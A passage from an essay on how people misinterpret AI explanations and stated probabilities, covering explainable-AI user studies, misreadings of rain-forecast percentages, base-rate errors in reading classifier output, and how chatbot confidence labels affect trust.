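| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 |
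| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People were clearly better at predicting the two-feature model's output when they could see its weights. With eight features, people who saw the weights did slightly worse than people who didn't. The last column hardly varies. People who could predict the simple model well did not follow it more closely, although following it would have improved their estimates.

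The experiment ended with two unusual apartments, one of which had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, although the researchers had expected them to be better at spotting the mistake. The two-feature model with visible weights was still the display that best helped people predict the model's output.

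A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results. In a third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at catching errors. In a fourth, visible weights did make them worse again, but not when participants were told that the apartments were unusual. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. The harm evidently depends on the procedure, but the expected benefit didn't appear in any of the four experiments. This supports the premise that knowing an explanation is correct or simple isn't enough to predict what readers will infer from it.

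### How often anyone tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the system. For example, dermatologists diagnose patients with and without the coloured patch, and the researcher compares their mistakes. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that laypeople can do, such as guessing a model's output, so it costs less. In a functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a stand-in for understanding, such as how many rules a model has, without any participants.

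Doshi-Velez and Kim think stand-ins for human understanding are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. The apartment experiments, which are human-grounded, show why validation should come first. A researcher who used visible weights as a stand-in would have ranked the eight-feature model as easier to understand when its weights were visible, but people predicted its output no better than when the weights were hidden.

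Many researchers never test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research publications. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers, which is the figure behind the title.

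The true share is probably a good deal higher. The search phrases didn't include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. The search would also have missed the apartment experiments, because their abstract mentions "experiments" and "participants" but not users or humans. The abstracts of the next three studies below also lack the required phrases. In addition, some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and don't claim to help lay readers.

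Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their claims. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated an explanation with users. That figure seems more representative of the better-known work.

The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some of the others had only two or three experts. In many, participants answered little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one.

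### Approval and understanding among professionals

A person who answers "yes" to that question likes the explanation or feels that it makes sense, but may not have understood it. People may like an explanation because it is short and well designed. Lai and Tan found that even random highlighting of words raised people's trust in a program. Some doctors might be just as satisfied if engineers accidentally swapped the coloured patches of two patients.

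Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, ran a similar study with professionals. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a type of model with a separate curve for each feature, like the pneumonia model. The other five used SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. For example, a person's education might raise the prediction and their age might lower it.

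The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the charts showed a sudden jump at 38. They counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or wish to test further as noticing a problem, but only 4 of the 11 participants reacted to the ages. One said of the jump: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

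Kaur and colleagues then showed similar charts to 197 people with machine-learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial, and asked what the axes meant. One axis on each chart showed a score for how much a feature pushed the prediction up or down or how much it mattered overall. Only 5.6% described this axis accurately for the charts that explained one person's prediction, and 1.9% did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half got it wrong altogether, often by mistaking the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income class.

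About half of the 197 participants saw altered charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the others did and were no less willing to deploy the model. Overall, about two thirds of participants leaned towards thinking the model was ready.

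Participants who rated their own understanding higher also tended to answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. These were questions such as which feature was the third most important, which people could answer from a chart without knowing what its numbers meant. The ratings may therefore have reflected skill at reading charts more than understanding of the model. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts better and were more reluctant to use the model.

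Some practitioners also have trouble with the background ideas that an explanation requires. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, designed explanations around the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. In the clinic where 20% of moles are malignant, the picture of the mole multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.56, so its weight of evidence for cancer is ln 1.56, or 0.44. Before the picture, the odds were 20 to 80, and their logarithm is −1.39. Adding the weight of evidence gives −0.94, which corresponds to a 28% chance of cancer.

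A doctor who sees only that the evidence for cancer is positive could conclude that the mole is probably malignant. To avoid this, she has to combine the weight of the evidence with the base rate, or prior class probability. Practitioners in the researchers' study could use the explanations, but some struggled with base rates. Since these practitioners build models, patients and doctors may well struggle too.

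### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

The charts in Kaur's study were hard to read, but readers also draw unsupported conclusions from explanations they find easy. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) with 200 British crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were about a program that estimated an anonymous person's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index.

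Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A feature-importance chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall. A decision surface mapped how one person's result would change if two measurements changed. A counterfactual described the smallest change that would turn a bad result into a good one. The fourth was the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree of yes-or-no questions. Xuan and colleagues used simple models so that every explanation would be faithful and any mistakes would come from the readers.

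For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. For instance, a feature-importance chart shows that a model relies heavily on insulin, but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk. The right answer to a statement about the direction is therefore "cannot infer".

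When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% answered correctly for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. When it didn't, the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, and the study's regression estimates imply roughly 20 to 27% for the other three. For feature importance and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could judge the statement were more confident than people who correctly saw that they couldn't.

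The format of the test may explain part of this. People taking a quiz expect the questions to have answers, and participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was correct four times. But readers outside an experiment also tend to assume that an explanation contains what they need, so the format may be fairly realistic.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The decision surface and feature importance were easier to understand than the model itself, but in the main regression they were not significantly more likely to mislead. The claim depends mostly on the counterfactual, which was fairly hard to understand and misled fewer people. The study does show that participants who better understood what an explanation said were no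 less likely to read too much into it.

### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, people rated how well they understood things like bicycles or rainbows, and lowered their ratings after they had to explain them.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same effect in readers of SHAP explanations. Forty people did the task on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. Everyone saw a table of loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. Red shading marked the details that raised the predicted risk, and blue marked those that lowered it. Participants could load more requests or change the details of an imaginary one to see what the model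 would predict.

The crowd workers rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only its predictions, and at 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about its output. Most of the questions asked them to place the predicted risk in one of five ranges. They answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their ratings fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation.

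The 40 participants with a moderator had similar results to the crowd workers. They explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 for the crowd workers, but answered an average of only 2.85 questions correctly. Their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write down what they had learned, which is the classic pattern of the illusion. The crowd workers' ratings barely changed at that point, perhaps because they put less effort into the writing.

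People who felt that they understood the model fairly well could predict it only a little better than chance, so the first two ratings alone would have made the explanations look successful. It isn't surprising that people rated themselves lower after learning that they had failed most of the test, and a harder or easier test might have changed the ratings by a different amount. The experiment also had no group that took the test without explanations, so the explanations may have helped people predict the model somewhat.

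### Confidence and accuracy in two experiments from 2026

The explanations in these studies were mostly charts and tables. Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which might be easier to understand or merely more persuasive. Cohen, Feng and colleagues found some evidence for both in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

In one experiment, 27 people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a paragraph by a language model or a heat map over the picture. They could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and it was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after the AI's answer, but rose to 3.81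 after the explanation.

That increase is small, and some of it might come from thinking about the puzzle a third time, since everyone saw the explanation last. In a second experiment, with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues gave separate groups different kinds of help. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. People who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between those who also got an explanation and those who didn't. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

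In one study, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only an AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw the AI's written explanation got 72.5% right, which is better than the AI's own 60%. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer, so the explanations did more than persuade people to agree. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, raising the score only to 55.5%.

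One plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question more easily than they can check a paragraph about shapes. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions, so the difference may partly reflect better explanations. Either way, written explanations can improve decisions, not just raise confidence.

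The other experiment from 2026, in Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues' *Quality Without Usefulness*, used two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with a written explanation based on SHAP. In the test of whether the explanation's content mattered, they estimated how large each forecast's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time without the explanation and 47.9% with it, a difference that was not significant. Their confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the explanation, and to 3.90 with one written for a different week.

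The explanations were more harmful when Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data used for the forecasts. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one, because the explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. This matters for systems in which one program reads another's explanations. Lukassen and colleagues think human readers might do even worse, but their experiment can't show this.

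### Crowd workers, low stakes and artificial tasks

Most of the people in these experiments had little reason to care about the result. In the first two apartment experiments, Goldstein and colleagues paid everyone $2.50, regardless of accuracy. Participants in Xuan's study took about 13 minutes to judge four explanations of a disease risk that wasn't theirs. A doctor with a real patient might read an explanation much more carefully, or might have only 30 seconds for it. It is therefore hard to say whether readers would understand explanations better or worse at work than in the experiments. Kaur's results suggest that professional experience reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

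The tasks were also simpler than most real ones. The models in the apartment and disease studies were small enough to show in full, and none of the experiments tested a coloured patch on a medical image. Cohen and colleagues chose questions for their second and third experiments so that the AI got exactly four in ten wrong. A doctor whose program errs once in fifty cases may stop checking it, even if people who expect frequent mistakes may stay alert. The share of errors that participants caught is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would catch in a clinic. Each participant used a system only briefly, so the results don't show whether readers learn from their mistakes over months of use.

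Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more trustworthy than the percentages. The experiment randomly assigned who saw the apartment model's weights, so differences in care or skill are unlikely to explain why people who saw them missed more of the error. An application-grounded test would be needed to find out whether dermatologists would react the same way.

Accuracy scores also count all wrong answers to a question equally, but users may consider some errors worse than others. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) presents a survey to measure which error rates people would accept from a particular system. It separates precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, from recall, the share of real cases that it catches. Two programs with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly on these measures, and people may accept one but not the other. For example,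 a doctor who removes ten harmless moles to avoid missing one melanoma may be deciding well, but she would do badly in an experiment that counted only correct diagnoses.

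## What people mistakenly take a predicted probability to mean

A doctor who reads "72% benign" has much less to interpret than someone reading a chart of feature contributions, but the screen doesn't show what the number is 72% of. It is a percentage of the moles that get this score. People who don't know that have to come up with their own answer. Much of what researchers know about those answers comes from studies of rain forecasts, which American media have given as percentages since 1965.

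### The wrong reference class

People use the wrong reference class when they think a percentage refers to something other than the cases the forecaster counted. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist discovered this only after switching to "out of every ten people", which seemed to make patients less anxious.

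In 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The choices were that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. When conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where "30% of the time" was the most common answer. People in all four European cities also picked "days" most often as the worst answer.

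Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. Dutch media had published rain probabilities since 1975 and Greek media didn't publish them at all, yet most people in both Amsterdam and Athens got the meaning wrong. People who had been exposed to these forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Forecasters rarely explain what the percentage refers to, and some explanations make things worse. The Dutch weather service's website, for example, explained a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

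An earlier study, *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), suggests that people misunderstand the event being forecast more than the probability itself. In a questionnaire given to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, 90% picked the correct statement of the odds for an 80% forecast. But only 39% knew that a 30% forecast gives the chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area, while 56% thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Only 28% correctly interpreted "precipitation is likely today", so removing the number would not have helped.

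Only 4 of the 79 respondents chose a share of the time or of the area, the two readings that were popular in Europe. This may be partly because respondents could choose only from the listed answers, and Murphy and colleagues offered "somewhere in the area" while Gigerenzer and colleagues did not.

Open questions have a different weakness, which is that people can answer them without showing how they understand the forecast. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues, in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, asked 92 students in Manchester to explain "a 60% chance of rain tomorrow" in their own words. Two thirds restated the forecast, and only 4% described a share of days like tomorrow. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues found that about half of people know what a 20% chance of rain means, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud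 their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). Because the results depend so much on the question, no single figure for how many people understand a rain forecast is very reliable.

A doctor can make the same mistake with the mole program by taking its 72% confidence for one mole as its overall accuracy, which is 85%. She is then applying to all moles a figure that describes only moles with that score. She will think the program gets more than a quarter of its cases wrong, and may dismiss it later when it gives another mole 99%. If she had seen the 99% first, she might have thought the program almost infallible.

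There is only indirect evidence that people do this. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model's confidence affected how accurate users thought it was and how willing they were to follow it. Users who have seen many cases can reasonably judge a model by its confidence, because if two calibrated models examine the same moles, the one with the higher average confidence is also more accurate. But it is a mistake to judge a model by its confidence in a single case.

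Asking a doctor two questions would distinguish these possibilities. Of 100 moles that the program scores at 72% benign, how many are benign? Of the next 100 moles it examines, how many will it label correctly? If the screen showed her both the 72% score and the program's 85% accuracy, she should answer 72 and 85. If she answers 72 to both, she has mistaken the program's confidence in one prediction for its overall accuracy.

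### A probability heard as yes or no

In a yes-or-no reading, a person takes "80% benign" to mean "it is benign". Classifiers encourage this more than weather forecasts do, because the screen usually shows a definite label before the number.

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe a broader error, which they call the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake an expression of uncertainty for a definite quantity. Two of the popular misreadings of a 30% chance of rain fit this description. Rain for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region, would mean that it is certain to rain, while the "days" reading allows for a dry day.

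In one experiment, Joslyn and Savelli showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that the temperature had an 80% chance of falling within. A prominent key explained this, but 36% of people still thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low. Moving the key and redrawing the bracket hardly helped. When the researchers gave the same information using only words and numbers, 94% of people identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

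Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people read a probability as a definite answer without noticing, because thinking about one outcome takes less effort than thinking about several. A definite answer is also convenient because people eventually have to decide whether to act.

People can mistake a particular symbol or number for a definite statement even when they know that forecasts are fallible. When Peachey and colleagues told their students that the forecast high was 20°C, without mentioning uncertainty, 85 of the 92 expected the temperature to land somewhere in a range.

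A literal yes-or-no reading of a plain percentage may be fairly uncommon. Murphy and colleagues asked what a 20% forecast means, and the wrong answers included "precipitation will not occur" and that the forecaster has no idea. At most 11 of the 79 participants chose either of these, but the instructions had told them that the task was about probabilities. Joslyn and Savelli warn that most studies can't detect yes-or-no readings because their questions likewise reveal that the answer involves uncertainty.

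A better question would not mention uncertainty: "The program has labelled 50 moles 'benign, 80%'. How many do you expect to be malignant?" If the program is calibrated, the answer is about ten. Someone who takes 80% to mean yes will answer none. A doctor who answers ten but then sends all 50 patients home without another thought is making a different mistake, misweighting.

Asking people to judge a forecast afterwards is less informative. Murphy and colleagues asked participants to rate forecasts made on days when it rained, and participants gave higher ratings to forecasts with higher probabilities of rain. The Brier score would rank the forecasts in the same order, so the ratings don't establish that people were applying a yes-or-no standard. They would show a misreading only if people thought that one wet day proved a 20% forecast wrong.

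### A probability taken for an amount

Readers can also mistake a predicted probability for an amount. A patient who reads "28% malignant" might think she has a mild or early-stage cancer. A candidate who is expected to get 52% of the vote might have an 85% chance of winning, and a reader who mistakes the 85% for a vote share will expect a landslide.

Some of the people Gigerenzer and colleagues interviewed in Amsterdam mistook the chance of rain for the amount of rain. One young woman said that the percentage "indicates the amount of rain that will fall". The confusion is understandable because Dutch forecasts often gave the expected rainfall in millimetres, sometimes right beside the percentage.

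Colour makes it easier, even for experts, to mistake a probability for an amount. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which professional weather forecasters saw a map of the chance of more than 0.01 inch of rain. A third of them thought deeper colour meant more rain. In another study, most of the emergency managers and water experts thought deeper colour on a seasonal rainfall map meant extremely high rainfall, when it meant a greater chance that the season would be wetter than normal. Both groups were used to maps on which colour shows a quantity.

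A doctor might make the same error with the coloured patch on the mole picture, taking deeper colour to mean more diseased tissue rather than more influence on the result. The weather studies show that professional training in a field is not enough to prevent this error, though they can't show that doctors make it.

The closest evidence about AI output comes from *When Should I Trust This?*, for which Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbot users. Some interviewees thought the percentage was the proportion of the answer that was accurate. That is a sensible guess with a chatbot, because an answer about a drug may contain a starting dose, a usual dose and a maximum, and "85%" could describe the share of its statements that are right. This reading is less tempting when a model classifies a mole, because the mole gets only one label, which is either right or wrong.

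Expecting more rain from a higher percentage is also not always a misreading. Murphy and colleagues point out that days with a high chance of rain tend to be cloudier and have longer or heavier rain. Advanced cancers may likewise be easier for a program to recognise, in which case they would get higher scores. The question therefore has to test what people think the number means, without penalising them for knowing about such patterns. One could ask whether a mole scored 30% malignant could turn out to be a more dangerous cancer than one scored 90%. It could, but anyone who reads the scores as severity will say no.

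### "Confident" taken for "already checked"

People who say they are confident often mean that they have looked into something, so a user may take "85% confident" to mean that the system has checked its answer. The mole program doesn't check its answer. It produces the label and the percentage in the same calculation, and nobody compares either with a biopsy. A chatbot may have consulted sources, but a user can't tell from its confidence figure alone whether it did.

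Warren and colleagues found this reading in interviews they held in March 2025 with eight Americans aged 16 to 29. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence shown either as "high" or "low" or as 85% or 30%. One 23-year-old said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought the percentage was the probability that the answer was correct, or the share of it that came from the cited source. Several people switched between meanings during the interview without settling on one.

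Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but some objected that a percentage is vague unless someone explains how the system calculated it. Some sensibly used the system's stated confidence to decide how much research to do themselves.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health questions, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 42% for games and role-playing. Almost everyone checked answers at least occasionally, mainly by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods, so few of these people seem to treat stated confidence as a way to check an answer.

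In the last part of the study, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. For example, the wrong answer about the snake plant recommended watering it every day. Some people saw no indication of reliability, and others saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence, expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence accompanied by source icons.

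Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a stated confidence level, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Changing the stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as changing whether the answer was right, although neither effect was large. Before learning whether the answer was right, participants trusted the chatbot slightly less when it expressed confidence in percentages than when it used labels, even though the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages.

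Once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Some of the difference may arise because confident answers started with higher ratings and had further to fall.

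Warren and colleagues warn that a user who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check too little. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody asked the 5,151 participants what they thought confidence meant, and the screenshots gave them nothing to check. If most of them had read high confidence as "already verified", the effect might have been bigger than 0.15 points, though people have little reason to look closely at a screenshot of someone else's question. The only evidence for this misreading is one quotation from an interview, which shows that it occurs but not how often.

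To find out how often people take a confidence figure to mean that an answer has been checked, researchers could show them two chatbot answers, one marked "85% confident" and one unmarked, and ask which the system has checked against a source. The correct response is that there is no way to tell. A follow-up study should record whether people who choose the marked answer do less checking themselves.

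### The reversed conditional

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and swapping the two usually changes its value. P(flagged | malignant) is the chance that a program flags a malignant mole. The doctor wants P(malignant | flagged), the chance that a flagged mole is malignant. In the skin-lesion competition, the winning program flagged 80% of the cancers, but only about 2% of the lesions it flagged were cancers. Anyone who confused the two probabilities would think that a flagged lesion had an 80% chance of being cancer.

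A calibrated predicted probability tells the doctor how likely a patient with a given score is to have cancer, which is what she needs to know. Doctors can more easily misread the performance figures that developers publish alongside it, such as the share of cancers caught or the rate of false alarms, because these describe how often the model flags patients with or without cancer.

Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, tested people taking introductory machine-learning courses. They described a program that never misses a lion in a photo but also reports a lion in 5% of photos of other animals. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion. They asked how likely it is that a photo really shows a lion when the program reports one. The answer is about 2%, because the program raises roughly 50 false alarms for each real lion it finds.

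Of the 98 people who were asked this question, 39% chose the right answer from a list of seven. The most common mistake, made by 32%, was "about 95%". The program correctly finds no lion in 95% of photos of other animals, and these people seem to have mistaken that figure for the chance that a reported lion is real. The remaining 29% gave other wrong answers, which could have come from guessing or bad arithmetic. The misreading therefore seems to affect about a third of the group, not all 61% who were wrong.

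In a second round, Mike and Hazzan asked 153 other learners the lion question along with an equivalent one about diseased tomato plants, which gave the figures as counts such as "5 out of 100 healthy bushes". This time, 50% got the lion question right, and 58% got the tomato question right. The results varied a lot between groups:

| Learners | Lion question asked alone | Lion question asked with the tomato question | Tomato question |
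|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in computing, engineering and data science | 20 of 51 (39%) | 42 of 68 (62%) | 47 of 68 (69%) |
| High-school computer science teachers | 5 of 26 (19%) | 9 of 34 (26%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| Researchers in social science and digital humanities | 13 of 21 (62%) | 26 of 51 (51%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |

Mike and Hazzan suggest that the tomato question helped people see how to solve the lion question. Almost all the improvement came from the undergraduates, while the researchers who took part did slightly worse in the second round. The two rounds also used different people, who were not randomly assigned, so the second group of undergraduates may have been better at probability. Across all learners, a rise from 39% to 50% would occur about 7% of the time with samples of this size even if the two groups were equally good.

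The finding that many learners fail the lion question is more secure, and it matches older results from medicine. Mike and Hazzan modelled the question on one that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals. In that group, 18% answered correctly. The machine-learning students may have done better because they could pick from a list and because many knew Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability.

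The lion question tests arithmetic as well as reading. A simpler question would test for the misreading alone: if the program flags 80 of every 100 cancers, how many of every 100 moles it flags are cancers? The answer depends on the base rate and the number of false alarms, neither of which is given. Anyone who answers 80 has mistaken the share of cancers that are flagged for the share of flagged moles that are cancers.

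### Ignoring how many cases lie behind the number

Some programs learn rules from data, such as "if a film came out in 2006 and is in English, it has a good rating". Developers usually report two figures with each rule. If a films fit both the conditions and the prediction, and b films fit the conditions but not the prediction, then

confidence = a / (a + b)

support = a / N

where N is the number of films in the data. Confidence in this sense is a share of past cases, so it differs from a classifier's confidence in a new one.

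Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, compare this rule, which has 80% confidence and 10% support, with a rule about one director's 2006 films, which has 90% confidence and 1% support. They expect people to be too impressed by the 90%. Psychologists have found that people, including psychologists who know statistics, tend to pay too much attention to how strong a pattern looks and too little to how much data supports it.

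If the data cover 1,000 films, the first rule holds for 100 of the 125 films that meet its conditions, and a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 72% to 86%. The second rule holds for 10 of the 11 that meet its conditions, with an interval from about 62% to 98%, so it may be better than the first but could easily be worse.

Which rule is better depends on the size of the data, which readers can't tell from either percentage. With a million films, a support of 1% means 10,000 films, and the second rule would almost certainly be better. So someone who prefers it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts, such as 80 well-rated films out of 100 that match the conditions, so that readers can see how much evidence there is.

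If engineers checked the mole program's 72% score against 1,000 test moles, chance would typically move the observed share by only one or two percentage points. With 25 test moles, chance would typically move it by about nine points. The doctor sees "72%" in both cases. She misreads the figure if she assumes it is equally reliable either way, and misweights it if she knows there were only 25 moles but ignores this.

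One could test for this by telling people that one program was right about 9 of 10 test moles and another about 800 of 1,000, then asking which program they are more confident would get more than three quarters of such moles right. The second program is the better choice, although its percentage is lower. Kliegr and colleagues say that their predictions come from general psychology and still need testing on machine-learning output.

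### From rain forecasts to classifiers

The most direct evidence about classifiers is for the reversed conditional, since Mike and Hazzan used a classifier in their question. But their learners solved a written puzzle and did not see real output. Warren and colleagues interviewed only eight people, using mock-ups of real AI products. The evidence for the yes-or-no reading, and for severity in particular, comes from weather forecasts.

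Some of the mistakes people make about rain forecasts can't apply to classifiers. Rain has a duration and an area, so a chance of rain can be misread as a percentage of time or of a region, but a 72% probability that a mole is benign can't sensibly be read either way. The missing information that leads to those mistakes is common to both, because a classifier's prediction, like a forecast, gives a probability for one event without specifying which cases were counted. Users then look for something the percentage could plausibly describe. A chatbot user might take it as the share of the answer that is accurate, and a doctor might take it as the program's overall accuracy.

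Doctors' training in medical statistics may help them read these numbers better than pedestrians do, but the Harvard results and the forecasters' mistakes with coloured maps are reasons not to count on it. Experience with a classifier might not help much either, since many people misread rain forecasts even though they find out every day whether it rained. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and she never learns the outcome for most of the moles she leaves alone.

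Researchers who want to measure these misreadings in a clinic should ask what the number means before other questions reveal that it expresses uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli recommend starting with an open question and showing each person only one format, because people learn from one question how to answer the next. This may be why the undergraduates did better on the lion question when they also saw the tomato question.

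People who interpret a forecast differently may still act alike. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked what chance of rain would make people take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who understood the forecast as a share of days, 54% for those who thought it meant a share of the time, and 51% for those who thought it meant a share of the region. The three groups would have carried umbrellas on nearly the same days, so misreading the forecast in these ways does little harm. Reversing a conditional probability can do far more harm, because it can make a 2% chance of cancer look like 80% or 95%, and few doctors would treat a patient with a 2% chance the same way as one with an 80% chance.

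## How people weigh a stated probability when they decide

A doctor can understand that "90% benign" means 90 of every 100 moles with this score are benign, yet treat the patient as she would treat one whose mole scored 70%. She may be giving the probability too little weight in her decision.

Someone who treats a stated probability of 90% as if it were lower may have good reasons for doing so. An experimenter has to rule those out before calling the behaviour biased.

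### Good reasons to discount a probability

A doctor may have good reason to remove a mole that is probably benign, because missing a cancer can do more harm than an unnecessary removal. Attitudes to risk can also affect the choice. Someone who takes a sure £80 over a 90% chance of £100 gives up £10 on average, but may do so because they dislike gambling, which is a preference and not an error.

The doctor may also have information that the program lacks. Suppose the mole has doubled in size since spring and, among moles with this score, such growth is four times as common in malignant ones as in benign ones. A 90% chance of being benign means odds of 9 to 1. The growth changes the odds to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. A doctor who puts the chance that this mole is benign at about 70% has weighed the evidence about right.

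A doctor may doubt the stated probability. If only 80% of the moles that a program scores as 90% likely to be benign are benign, she should lower her estimate. If she has never seen a calibration test from her own clinic, she has to guess how much to lower it.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) turns this into a rule that researchers can blame people's poor decisions on a bias only if they gave those people the information a perfectly rational agent would need to find the best choice. For the mole program, that would include the cost of each kind of mistake and how often the program is right at each level of confidence. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported biased behaviour, only 10 met this standard in any experimental condition. The other 29 couldn't establish that people were biased, though they may well have been.

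### The probability weighting curve

Gambles with stated odds and prizes come closer to meeting that standard, because people know exactly what they can win and how likely it is. In such experiments, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the pattern in 1992 with this formula:

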